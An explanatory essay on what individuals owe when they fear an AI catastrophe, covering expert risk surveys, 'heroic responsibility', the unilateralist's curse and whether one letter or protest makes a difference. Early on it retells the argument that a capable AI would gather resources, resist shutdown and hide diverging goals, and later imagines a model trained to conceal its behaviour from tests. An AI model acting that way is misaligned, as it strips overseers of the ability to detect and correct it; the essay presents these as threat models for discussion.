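# Personal responsibility and moral burden among people who fear an AI catastrophe

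## The people, their fears and what "responsible" means

Some people believe that advanced artificial intelligence could kill humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Many of them ask whether they are personally obliged to change careers, give money, protest or quit a job that adds to the danger, or whether they may carry on as before. Philosophers have argued for decades about what individuals owe in the face of famine, war and climate change, and people who worry about AI use many of the same ideas, plus a few that developed in their own circles. Their answers range from treating the whole outcome as their own task to deciding that a danger this large is for governments and companies to handle.

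### What people fear

An AI catastrophe is an outcome in which advanced AI kills a large part of humanity or permanently takes away humanity's control over its future, which could happen without any deaths. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of how fast to develop AI, defines catastrophe only as an irreversible loss of human control.

The definition excludes mass unemployment, a flood of faked videos or a cyberattack that closes hospitals for a month. It also excludes some events that other studies call catastrophic. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts about AI risks up to 2030. The experts estimated a chance of about 20% that AI would acquire dangerous weapons capabilities or do harm on a scale that could cost millions of lives.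 Millions of deaths would be among the worst events in history, but most of humanity would still be alive and in charge afterwards.

The usual account of how AI could cause a catastrophe starts from the system's goals. TimesLIVE's *From hallucinating AI chatbots to wiping out humanity* (2026) retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's story of a machine that is told only to make paperclips and turns everything, including people, into them. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system can't reach its goal once someone switches it off, so a sufficiently capable system would tend to gather resources and resist shutdown. If it could also improve itself, its operators might not learn that its goals differed from theirs until they could no longer stop it.

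This argument is about systems that do not exist yet. Evan Hubinger leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic (alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend). Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reported that in September 2026 he called the risk from present models low but warned that later ones could kill everyone.

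### Who fears it

Hubinger put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He was backing a colleague, Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned in protest. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, also says at least 10%, a figure he calls "ridiculously high" in The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared the odds to a coin toss in one of the interviews that the nonprofit Palisade Research filmed with current and former staff of AI companies. According to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative because it found people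 through its own contacts, members of safety teams are overrepresented, and it had released only 12 of its 22 interviews. NDTV reports that hundreds of AI employees called for a slowdown in an open letter in July 2026, a broader sign of unease inside the companies.

Outside the companies, Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who joined the US government's AI Safety Institute in 2024, sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, 2026). The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, wants the world to delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040 (Axios, *First look*, 2026). David Krueger, who runs the nonprofit Evitable, argued in the Los Angeles Times that people are handing AI more and more power as it automates the economy.

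The best evidence of how common such fears are comes from AI Impacts, a research group that surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. It ran the latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2023. About one in ten replied, and 1,580 respondents remained after it removed those it had invited by mistake.

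The main question asked for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reprints this wording from the 2023 survey. The median answer was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, pulled up by a minority who gave very high numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51% of researchers gave at least 10% and 26% gave at least 25%. Researchers were far from a consensus in the 2023 round, when the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026).

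The surveys are decent evidence of what researchers believe, but rather poor evidence of what will happen. Only 10% of those asked responded, and the worried (or the irritated) could easily have answered more readily than everyone else. AI Impacts complains in its *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underrate its methods, but it also thinks that staff of the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues it drew on. The answers also predate the events of 2025 and 2026. More seriously, there is nothing to check them against. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) says that no scientific method can determine the odds. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate whose research underlies much of modern AI, told the BBC that odds of 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, but added that "Nobody knows how to estimate it,"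 according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

Hinton and Hubinger also specify a time period, which the survey question leaves open. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* treats catastrophe as a hazard, a chance per month that accumulates, so that a cumulative hazard of $H$ gives a probability of $1 - e^{-H}$. A 10% chance corresponds to an $H$ of about 0.105, which is roughly 1% a year if spread evenly over ten years and about 0.2% a year over fifty. Two people who both say "10%" may therefore differ fivefold on the risk for next year if one means ten years and the other means fifty.

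Giving a high number also doesn't mean that the danger is someone's main worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that only 3% of 3,718 researchers named existential risk in answer to the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Nearly a quarter named misuse, overuse or something similar. Karanam, of University College London, adds that the 3% figure held in both academia and industry, though a larger group did mention control or alignment. I don't think these results contradict the AI Impacts figures.

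 A researcher can put the chance at 10% when somebody asks and spend the rest of the week thinking about biased hiring software.

The evidence that AI researchers want to slow down is weaker than the headlines suggest. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping work on the most advanced models. The survey is very probably one that Cybernews ran online from 1 to 9 October among people who had published or contributed to AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 39.2% of them wanted development to slow and 15.7% wanted a temporary halt, a total of 54.9%, while 25.5% wanted to keep the present pace.

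But Cybernews had only 103 respondents. The percentages fit 56 people out of 102 who answered, so there would be no majority if five of them had chosen differently. "Stopping" is also a strong word for a temporary halt. The much larger AI Impacts survey asked a different question, which pace over the next five years would make researchers most optimistic, and found an even split. Portfolio reports that 34% said slower, 34% faster and 29% the current pace. Opinion may well have changed in the two years between the surveys, but a sample of 103 is too small to establish that. The two surveys are closer on the danger itself. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* says that more than four in ten of the Cybernews respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe this century.

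People with no link to the field worry too. In mid-September 2026, Public First polled more than 2,000 people in each of six Western countries for Politico. Between 55% and 65%, depending on the country, saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity, and on average 12% thought it almost certain, according to IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. The poll came days after Coxon's resignation had filled the news, and choosing "moderate risk" in a survey takes little conviction, but the results still show that the fear extends beyond a few hundred specialists.

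People's estimates of the risk also depend on the company they keep. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) found that the median audience member at a Harvard event arrived with an estimate between 40% and 60%, and its first explanation is that the audience was self-selected. Someone who regularly attends such events will come to think of 10% as complacent. Asking a chatbot is unlikely to provide an independent check. Kauk put the survey question to 241 language models, got a median of 10.0% with little spread, and concluded that the models were probably repeating what humans had already published.

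### Four senses of "responsible"

People who say they feel responsible for preventing an AI catastrophe can mean several things, and arguments go wrong when the meaning changes partway through. The example of a forest fire can help distinguish four of these meanings.

- **Cause.** A camper lights a new stove, a defective valve fails, and the dry grass catches. The camper caused the fire and did nothing wrong.
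- **Blame.** The factory inspector who passed the valve without looking at it is to blame for the fire.
- **Role.** The ranger on duty neither lit the fire nor made a mistake, but dealing with fires is her job.
- **Duty to prevent.** A hiker comes across the first flames, alone, with a full bottle of water. She ought to put them out before they spread.

The hiker did not cause the fire, is not to blame for it and holds no post in the forest, but she is still responsible for doing something about it. Her responsibility is forward-looking, a duty to bring about or prevent something whether or not one caused the problem. The inspector's responsibility is backward-looking, meaning that he is answerable, and in his case to blame, for something that has happened. If the hiker walks on, she will also acquire some backward-looking responsibility, for leaving the fire to burn rather than for starting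 it.

A role can make someone responsible for an outcome, not just for trying to achieve it. Adams (2014), in *No-Fault Responsibility for Outcomes*, imagines a building contractor who has agreed to finish a college dormitory by a set date but is delayed by strikes, accidents and bad weather. Although he has been prudent throughout, he still owes the college an explanation and an apology, and perhaps a financial penalty, because he promised a finished building. Adams thinks such responsibilities have moral force largely because people count on each other for outcomes.

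Nobody was counting on the hiker in that way. She has a duty to make a reasonable attempt to put out the fire, or to run to the ranger's hut if it is already too big for her bottle, but she is not answerable for whether the forest survives. "I have a duty to help prevent this" implies "I am answerable for whether it is prevented" only with a further premise. Ed's contract supplies that premise, but no contract puts any single person in charge of preventing an AI catastrophe.

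### Three questions

Worried people also tend to run together three questions. What must I do? What would I be to blame for? How should I feel?

Suppose the hiker empties her bottle on the fire and runs for help, but the forest burns anyway. She did what she had to do and nobody can fairly blame her, yet she may lie awake wondering whether she ran fast enough. A second hiker walks past the flames, and rain puts them out ten minutes later. He failed in his duty, even though he feels fine. A third hiker mistakes the smoke for morning mist, as anyone might have done, and isn't to blame for failing to do what was needed.

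The same gaps exist with AI. A person who feels guilty may take the guilt as proof that they have neglected a duty, but it could as easily come from exhaustion or from the people they spend time with. Another person correctly notices that nobody would ever blame a nurse for an AI catastrophe and infers that nurses need do nothing about it, but that doesn't follow.

Blame is an especially awkward guide here. If the chance of catastrophe is 10%, by far the most likely outcome is that none happens and there is none to blame anyone for. In the worst catastrophes, nobody would be left to blame anyone. A person could therefore be blamed mostly for how they act now on a risk they believe is real. A duty to prevent catastrophe avoids this problem because it depends on what a person can reasonably believe and do beforehand.

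### Three invented people

Pavel, Hanna and Joyce are invented. Each puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%, with no time limit. This matches the median answer in the latest AI Impacts survey, whose question also had no time limit. Because their estimates are the same, any difference in what they ought to do must come from their situations.

Pavel is an engineer who trains large models at an AI company. He is good at the work and well paid, but the company could find someone else to do it. His job is to make training runs succeed, and another team handles safety. If a successor of the models he trains led to a catastrophe, he would be one of its many causes, but it is debatable whether he would also be to blame. Adams holds that people who do something dangerous, such as driving a car, can own the bad results even when they were right to take the risk, but he is discussing risks whose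 probability is typically "reassuringly low". Pavel does not find a 10% chance of catastrophe reassuring, although his own contribution to the risk is far smaller than that.

Hanna is an independent safety researcher who lives on one-year grants and studies how to tell when a model is concealing what it does. Unlike Pavel and Joyce, she has a role that bears on the danger. Her responsibility in that role is modest, because her funders rely on her only for honest research and no sensible funder would expect her to make the world safe.

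Joyce is a nurse on a hospital ward, with two children and no technical skill. She read about the danger in the newspapers. She has a vote, an evening or so a week and a little money to spare. She did nothing to cause the danger, is not to blame for it and has no job that includes dealing with it, so if she is responsible at all, it can only be in the way the hiker was. But the hiker was alone with the fire in front of her and water in her hand, while Joyce is one of millions of people, most of them as well placed as she is, and it is far from obvious what she could do to help.

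## Heroic responsibility: treating the whole outcome as one's own task

A hiker who comes across a forest fire has to make a reasonable attempt to put it out, but she isn't answerable for whether the forest survives. Heroic responsibility removes that limit. Someone who takes it on treats an outcome as their own task until they have achieved it, and doesn't accept rules, roles or other people's duties as excuses.

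### A speech in a Harry Potter novel

The term comes from *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, a novel that Eliezer Yudkowsky published online in instalments between 2010 and 2015. Yudkowsky has warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, and he wrote the book partly to teach his ideas about reasoning. In chapter 75, Harry and Hermione argue about bullies at their school. Hermione thinks the responsible thing is to tell Professor McGonagall, a senior teacher, and let her deal with it. Harry says heroic responsibility means that "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault". By his standard, if Hermione tells McGonagall and the bullying goes on, Hermione has failed, even if she did her best. Her job ends only when the other girls are safe for good. LessWrong, a discussion site that Yudkowsky founded, quotes Harry's explanation beneath its definition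 of the term.

Taken literally, this is a strange claim about blame, because the bullies surely deserve some. Readers who discussed the chapter on Reddit found a more sensible meaning, and Yudkowsky endorsed the thread for their replies. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quotes one of them, who wrote that it doesn't really matter whose fault something is and that responsibility refers to "what you are willing to do about it". On this reading, Harry is using the language of blame to describe forward-looking responsibility, so anyone who takes him literally takes on the blame as well.

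The idea of heroic responsibility is older than the phrase. LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility*, an index of posts on the subject, includes two that Yudkowsky wrote in October 2008, "Trying to Try" and "Shut up and do the impossible!" It also includes "On saving the world" (2014) by Nate Soares, who soon afterwards became head of the AI research institute that Yudkowsky had co-founded. The idea probably appealed to people who feared AI because no existing job came with the duty of preventing a catastrophe, and Yudkowsky had made the problem his career without being asked.

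He has applied the same idea at home. His partner suffered in dark winters and the light boxes on sale were too weak for her, so she spent one winter in Chile while he wired up a string of 25 LED bulbs to imitate the sky. He doubted that he would have done either without this notion of responsibility. The idea suited this problem because one person could plausibly solve it and a failed attempt would have cost little more than some light bulbs, but an AI catastrophe is a very different sort of problem.

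### The argument and its premises

For someone worried about AI, the reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. It matters enormously whether humanity avoids an AI catastrophe.
2. I can't rely on anybody else to make sure that it does.
3. My role, the rules and my best efforts would not excuse a failure.
4. So avoiding the catastrophe is my task.

Pavel, Hanna and Joyce each put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, so they can hardly deny the first premise. But that premise is only about how much is at stake. It is just as true for everyone else alive, so it doesn't establish whose job it is to prevent a catastrophe.

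The second premise could mean either that other people might fail, which is true of almost anything, or that they will do nothing useful. If McGonagall could fail, Hermione has a reason to follow up. She can tell McGonagall about the bullying, see whether it stops, and complain to someone more senior if it doesn't. Pavel can likewise take a worrying result to his company's safety team and later find out what the team did with it. Taking over the whole job would make sense only if other people were useless, and even then only for someone who could do it better. Joyce may be right to distrust the AI companies, but she can't run their safety tests.

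The belief that one can't rely on anyone else also cannot be true for everyone who holds it. Suppose ten researchers each reach this conclusion and vow to do whatever it takes. Each now has nine determined allies, so the belief has become doubtful for all ten. If they don't find this out, they will probably waste a good deal of effort. A hundred people who each attempt a whole problem may all get stuck at the same early stage, when they could have finished it by taking on 1% each.

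The third premise is better than it looks. Around 1900 E. D. Morel, a clerk at a Liverpool shipping company, noticed that its ships brought rubber and ivory out of King Leopold's Congo and took back little except officers, guns and ammunition. He concluded that the Congolese were being forced to work without pay. Investigating this was not part of his job, but that would have been a poor excuse for keeping quiet. He resigned and campaigned against the regime for years. Even so, he shared the task with Roger Casement, a British consul who had collected testimony in the Congo, and with a large association of supporters.

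So a role doesn't always excuse someone who sees a wrong and ignores it, but that doesn't mean roles never excuse anything. In a hospital, a specialist might recommend a scan for a patient he has never met. A technician runs it with only a vague idea of the reason, a pharmacist works out the dose for a diagnosis she knows at second hand, and the patient gets better. If they all treated the recovery as their personal task and second-guessed each other, the patient would probably do worse.

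Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg, whose 2014 discussion also appears in LessWrong's index, was working as a nurse when she wrote it. She described a very heavy patient whose heart and kidneys were failing and who was struggling to breathe. The doctor kept putting off a ventilator. To a nurse at the bedside that might look like the sort of dithering that calls for a hero, but the doctor had a good reason, which was that a ventilator would probably have meant six months in hospital and a tracheotomy. Dixon-Luinenburg accepted heroic responsibility for herself and expected to leave nursing because of it. She nevertheless decided not to recommend it to the good nurses on her unit. She predicted that they would think she looked down on them, or else would adopt the idea and burn out. (She later wrote in defence of people who would rather be sidekicks than heroes.)

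Her prediction is one nurse's guess about her colleagues, but the problem she raised is real. Defenders of heroic responsibility reply that it includes responsibility for the system, so if overriding a doctor would damage the hospital, a heroically responsible nurse talks to him instead. That reply is fair, but it means that on nearly every shift she would act just like an ordinary conscientious nurse.

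The nursing case is also an imperfect guide to AI. Joyce trusts the routines on her ward because hospitals have treated millions of patients and learned which routines work. Nobody has that kind of record for preventing an AI catastrophe, so "Leave it to the people whose job it is" is weaker advice about AI than about medicine.

### Ought implies can

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would conflict with the principle that "ought implies can", which philosophers usually trace to Immanuel Kant. It holds that a person can have a duty to do something only if she is able to do it. Neither Joyce nor Hanna nor Pavel can prevent an AI catastrophe. Even if Pavel resigned, his employer could quickly replace him. By this principle, none of them has a duty to prevent the catastrophe.

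Defenders sometimes answer that people say "can't" far too quickly. Hanna may tell herself that no AI company would ever share its internal data with an outsider when she has never asked one. The defenders are right about cases like this, and it would help her work a lot to treat "impossible" as "I haven't tried yet." But persistence can't give her control over the whole outcome. Even if she asked every company in the world, the outcome would still depend on governments, on what rival developers do and on how hard the technical problem turns out to be.

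A more promising answer is to treat the conclusion as an aim. A doctor can aim to cure a patient who will probably die, and that aim will make her act differently from a doctor who aims only to follow the protocol. Similarly, Hanna could aim for the world to survive advanced AI, not only to publish respectable papers before her grant ends. "Ought implies can" doesn't rule this out, because having an aim isn't the same as having a duty to succeed.

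Adams gives this version some support. He thinks a responsible person has an aim that only the actual outcome can satisfy. Parents, for example, have to make sure their children eat, and trying to feed them isn't enough. He considers "I'll do the best I can" at most half a promise, because anyone who says it is implicitly warning others not to rely on them too much.

The two differ over fault. Adams borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, in which a man tries to rescue someone from a burning building and accidentally drops them from a twelfth-storey window. Adams expects the rescuer to feel terrible about his own part in the death, not only about the death itself. But he thinks guilt would not quite be appropriate, because the man did nothing wrong. Harry's "it's always your fault" does not allow for that distinction, which people who fail at something nearly impossible badly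 need.

Adams also has a different account of how people become responsible for an outcome. He discusses four ways of becoming responsible without fault: making a contract or promise, doing something dangerous, being in charge of something dangerous, and belonging to a family or community. He doesn't claim that the list is complete, but it leaves out deciding by oneself to take responsibility for an outcome, which fits the rest of his account. His building contractor is responsible for the whole dormitory because the college agreed to put him in charge and let him choose the subcontractors and the schedule. The subcontractors are responsible for less because they have less control.

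By that standard, the chief executive of Pavel's company bears a good deal of responsibility, and Pavel bears rather less. Joyce belongs to a political community but has not signed a contract or put anyone in danger. For Adams, membership chiefly means being willing to carry part of the burden when the community acts, for example by paying taxes. None of the three controls enough to be responsible for the whole outcome. Adams adds that a firm promise can be irresponsible when the odds are heavily against keeping it, as a promise to prevent an AI catastrophe single-handedly surely would be.

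### Negative responsibility

Heroic responsibility resembles the older view that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. In 1973 the British philosopher Bernard Williams called this view "negative responsibility" and argued against it. He thought that anyone who judges actions only by their consequences seems committed to it, since on that approach it makes no difference whether a death results from my action or from someone else's action that I could have stopped.

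Williams tested the view on a traveller named Jim, who arrives in a small South American town to find soldiers about to shoot twenty captives. Their captain makes him an offer. If Jim shoots one captive himself, the other nineteen will go free, and if he refuses, one of the captain's men, Pedro, will kill all twenty. According to negative responsibility, Jim's refusal would make him as responsible for the twenty deaths as if he had killed them himself, so the answer is obvious. Williams was inclined to think that Jim should shoot, but he denied that it was obvious. He also objected to describing the deaths as something that Jim would bring about, as though Pedro were a piece of machinery through which Jim's refusal killed people. Pedro would be the one who killed them. (Williams's other well-known case, a chemist named George who is offered a job in weapons research, is closer to Pavel's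 situation.)

Something similar is true of AI. Suppose Joyce stays at home on the evening of a protest, and an AI company later loses control of a system. The company still built that system, and her absence does not mean that its engineers were acting for her.

Harry's idea is harsher than negative responsibility, which covers only what a person could have prevented. Under negative responsibility, Joyce would have to answer for whatever difference her free evenings could have made, which may be close to nothing. Under Harry's speech, taken literally, she would have to answer for the entire catastrophe. Someone who accepts negative responsibility can also pass a task on with a clear conscience. If another researcher would do Hanna's project better, Hanna should hand it over and forget about it. Someone with heroic responsibility may hand over the work but remains responsible for the result.

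### Chosen or assigned?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography and a longtime participant in debates about AI risk, has asked how heroic responsibility could apply to more than one problem at a time. There are countless problems that nobody is going to solve. If that is enough to make a person responsible for a problem, then that person is responsible for all of them, which is absurd. Joyce would have to prevent an AI catastrophe, eradicate malaria and get her brother-in-law to stop drinking, and she would have no acceptable excuse for failing at any of them.

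Defenders answer that heroic responsibility is voluntary. A person takes it on for a particular problem, and she has not failed in any responsibility by leaving other problems alone, even if they then go unsolved.

This answers Dai's question but gives up the original argument. If a task becomes mine only when I choose it, then its importance and other people's unreliability can't show that it is already mine. The argument might persuade Hanna that the task is worth choosing, but it can't show that Joyce does wrong by declining it. Harry is less careful about this than his defenders, because he spends the scene telling Hermione, who hasn't chosen any such task, that she isn't thinking responsibly. People who worry about AI do this to one another too. A friend who tells Joyce that she would give up her weekends if she really cared is assigning her a task, and Joyce can reply that it becomes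 hers only if she chooses it.

If people choose the task, they should also be able to give it up. Some defenders say that heroic responsibility includes noticing when to give up, which is hard to reconcile with a job that lasts until the other girls are permanently safe. I think their version is better, because without that limit the idea is likely to lead to what the campaigner Holly Elmore calls overresponsibility.

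### Heroes at the head of companies

Choosing a task doesn't make it a good one. *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral*, a November 2025 post under the pseudonym Dumbledore's Army, uses Martin Luther King and Osama bin Laden as examples. King could have told himself that he was one minister in one church, and bin Laden that leading a holy war was somebody else's job. Both took heroic responsibility, so the goal should be judged first.

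Dai thinks that heroic responsibility, or an equivalent idea that didn't come from Yudkowsky, has contributed to the race between AI companies, because the leaders of each company believe or claim that they are saving the world and so feel justified in pressing ahead without the world's consent. He also thinks the idea weakens the institutions that are supposed to restrain such people. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. If Altman believed that the board was obstructing a mission on which humanity's future depended, heroic responsibility would seem to have obliged him to fight it.

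The first part of the charge is hard to establish. Money, rivalry and ordinary ambition would be enough to explain a race, and some of Dai's critics doubt that the leaders of the big companies think in these terms. Others suspect that the desire for power came first and the sense of responsibility later. The second part does not depend on anyone's motives. Boards, courts and separated powers exist because even well-meaning people make mistakes about what is good. They work only if people defer to them even when sure they are right. Someone who has learned to regard "another person is in charge" as an excuse will find deferring harder.

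The main reply is that heroic responsibility applies only within ordinary moral rules. A person must do everything she can to secure the outcome, short of lying, stealing, hurting people or fooling herself. The text of chapter 75 permits this reading. Harry says that following the school rules is no excuse, which strictly implies that keeping the rules is not enough, but not that anyone may break them. Yudkowsky has often written that high stakes do not cancel moral rules, and anyone who infers from a fear of AI that violence is justified has misunderstood him. But the phrase "no matter what" conveys these limits poorly, and some readers will remember it better than the essays that qualify it.

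A bigger gap in the reply is that a chief executive can defeat a board without lying, by persuading investors and staff to take his side. He has then kept every ordinary moral rule, yet the board has still failed to check him. Dai objects that the proposed repair is untested, whereas boards and courts have a record, if an imperfect one. It seems wiser to ask people to respect those institutions directly than to hope that heroes will work out for themselves when to stop.

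### The unilateralist's curse

Good people with a shared goal can also do harm simply because there are several of them. Suppose Hanna discovers a way to train a model to conceal its behavior from every existing test. If she publishes, other researchers can build better tests, but anybody who wants a deceptive model will have instructions for making one. Suppose nine other researchers have made the same discovery, publishing it would do more harm than good, and each of the ten has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging that it would do good.

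Each researcher is 95% likely to get it right. But the secret holds only if all ten do, and the chance of that is $0.95^{10}$, or about 60%. The chance that at least one of them publishes is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40.$$

With fourteen researchers the probability passes 50%, and with a hundred it is above 99%. This can happen even if none of them is reckless or selfish.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) named the problem after the winner's curse in auctions. The winner of an auction has often paid too much because, as Armstrong (2016) observes in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, all the other bidders thought the item was worth less. In the 2016 paper's model, each person's estimate of an action's value is the true value, $V$, plus a random error. If $F$ is the cumulative distribution of those errors, the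 chance that one person mistakes a harmful action for a good one is $p = 1 - F(-V)$, and the chance that at least one of $N$ people does so is $1 - (1-p)^N$. If the action's true value is one standard deviation below zero, a single person makes this mistake about 16% of the time. With four people, the chance that at least one goes ahead is about one half.

The 40% figure depends on the errors being independent. People who fear an AI catastrophe tend to read the same writers and go to the same events, so their mistakes probably overlap. If all ten researchers made exactly the same mistakes, the chance would fall to 5%. For a real group, it is presumably somewhere in between.

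Heroic responsibility could again raise the chance that someone publishes. A researcher who is unsure about publishing will normally take her colleagues' silence as a warning. If she has learned to treat other people's caution as a failure to get the job done, she will discount that warning. If this raised each researcher's chance of going ahead from 5% to 10%, the chance that at least one in a group of ten publishes would rise from 40% to 65%. Ordinary moral rules give little protection, since publishing a scientific paper doesn't usually break any.

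Bostrom and colleagues propose that people in this position should become just reluctant enough to act alone to cancel the effect. To bring the overall chance back down to 5%, each of the ten researchers would have to cut their own chance of erring about tenfold, to roughly 0.5%. They could talk to one another first, if they know who the others are and can do so without spreading the secret. Otherwise, Hanna can become more cautious by asking how good an idea publishing would look if she knew the other nine had all held back, since her decision changes something only in that case. In one version of the model, a person deciding alone should act whenever her estimate of the value is above zero. The threshold rises to 0.54 standard deviations with two people and to 1 with four.

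The same arithmetic can also count against inaction, because it applies when any one person can block something good. A hero can do as much damage by refusing to sign a flawed treaty as by publishing a dangerous result. For example, ten companies might agree to slow down only if all of them sign. If each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly thinking the agreement harmful, it has about a 40% chance of collapsing.

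Historical cases are of limited help. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could cause an enormous explosion, and at first he resolved to tell nobody. When war broke out he feared that Germany was working on a bomb, so he confided in colleagues, which started Britain's atomic bomb project. He later left the Manhattan Project, the American-led effort to build the bomb, after deciding he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether his first decision was a mistake. They are more confident that Thomas Austin made one in 1859, when he released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia because he thought a few could do little harm.

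*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* replies that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not clearly favour conformity. The objection has some force. The formula assumes that the action is harmful, so it can't show how often lone initiatives are harmful. When an action is good and most people are too timid to take it, it helps to have many people who could act alone, as in Morel's case. The curse gives Hanna a reason to set a higher bar when several people could do the same irreversible thing, and it gives Pavel a reason to do so before he leaks his company's model to expose its dangers. It gives Joyce no reason to hesitate before writing to her representative, because her letter can't commit anybody else to anything.

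## How much one person can change and how much can be asked

Joyce's letter to her representative may be useless. The office gets thousands of letters, and it is hard to believe that hers will change the representative's vote. Nefsky, in *Climate Change and Individual Obligations*, points out that signing a petition or joining a protest raises the same doubt. If the doubt is right, Joyce seems to have no reason to write. The usual answer is to estimate how much her contribution is worth, but the estimate can be so high that it implies she should give up all her evenings.

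### The threshold calculation

In *Do I Make a Difference?*, Kagan (2011) describes two ways in which many acts can together do great harm although each seems to do none. In the first, each act has an effect too small to notice, as when each of a thousand switches on a torture machine raises the current by an amount the victim can't feel. In the second, most acts have no effect and one has a large effect. For example, a butcher who buys chickens in crates of 25 orders another crate only after every twenty-fifth sale. A customer who doesn't know the count has a 1 in 25 chance of causing an order for 25 more chickens, an average of one chicken per purchase.

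Most things that might prevent an AI catastrophe, such as a new law or a company's decision to stop a training run, are like the butcher's order because they either happen or don't. Derek Parfit had already reasoned this way about voting in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, which Kagan says greatly influenced his own paper.

Suppose a campaign for a safety law will succeed if enough people each give it one evening. Nobody knows how many evenings it needs, but every number from 1 to $M$ is equally likely. If $k$ other people take part, and $k$ is less than $M$, Joyce's evening changes the outcome only if the campaign needs exactly $k + 1$ evenings. The chance of that is $1/M$, however many others there are.

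Let $M$ be 10,000, and suppose that the law would cut the chance of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, from 10% to 9.9%. Joyce's evening then lowers the chance of catastrophe by

$$\frac{1}{10{,}000} \times 0.001 = \frac{1}{10{,}000{,}000}.$$

Her expected difference is the change that her action makes to the probability of an outcome, multiplied by the size of that outcome. If the catastrophe would kill all 8 billion people now alive, and she changes its probability by one in ten million, her expected difference is 800 lives. The figure leaves out everyone not yet born. It would be lower for a catastrophe that left survivors, and it is hard to estimate for one that took away humanity's control without killing anybody.

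The difference a person can expect to make may not match their share of the credit. Kagan borrows an example from Parfit in which five people together save 25 lives, although four of them would have been enough. The fifth adds nothing to the group, so if there is somebody else whom only he could save, he should go to that person instead. Dividing the credit would give him five lives, which would seem to justify joining the group even if the other person died as a result. Joyce likewise needs to know what the campaign would lose if she stayed at home.

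### When the chance is far from the average

The weak point is the assumption that every number from 1 to $M$ is equally likely. *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* (Budolfson, 2018) challenges it with the example of Richard, who prints 20,000 paper T-shirts at the start of each month. He has always sold between 14,000 and 16,000. If he ever sells more than 18,000, he will print 25,000 the next month. Anyone who knows Richard's sales knows that he is almost certainly not about to sell exactly 18,001. A buyer's chance of causing 5,000 extra shirts is therefore far below the 1 in 5,000 that someone reasoning from averages might estimate, and the expected effect of buying a shirt is practically zero. Budolfson thinks that real supply chains contain similar buffers, because shops and wholesalers always have some waste that absorbs the loss of a single customer.

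Campaigns can have buffers too. Suppose Joyce knows that her representative ignores anything under 8,000 letters and that the campaign will produce about 3,000. Her letter is then almost certainly wasted, and the 800 lives shrink to nearly nothing. If she instead expects about 8,000 letters, give or take a couple of hundred, her chance of sending the decisive one is around 1 in 500, twenty times the average.

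*When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020) gives a useful reply to Budolfson. If the campaign is 5,000 letters short, another thousand people would waste their evenings too. The best reasons for one person not to take part are usually reasons for the whole group not to, so we don't face a paradox where each person is right to stay at home but the group is wrong to. The organisers should recruit on a different scale or try something else.

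Isaacs, Lerner and Russell (2022), in *Counting Your Chickens*, use production data to answer Budolfson. They argue that buying many chickens has an expected effect that isn't negligible, and that the effect of buying one ordinarily isn't negligible either, because the effects of the single purchases have to add up to the effect of the many. Nobody has similar data for AI campaigns showing how much legislation a given number of letters produces, or how much safety that legislation produces. Joyce therefore knows less about her effect than Richard's customers know about theirs. The 1/M formula is still a guess for her, though a less foolish one than it is for them.

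### Helping without being decisive

In *The Problem of Collective Impact*, Nefsky (2016) rejects an assumption that both sides of this dispute share, that an act can help bring something about only if it makes a difference to whether it happens. She describes a voter who wanted Hillary Clinton to beat Donald Trump. Such a voter probably didn't imagine that her ballot would decide the election, but she did think of it as progress, however small, towards getting Clinton into the White House. Nefsky thinks the voter was right. If so, Joyce has a reason to write her letter even if she is sure it won't be decisive.

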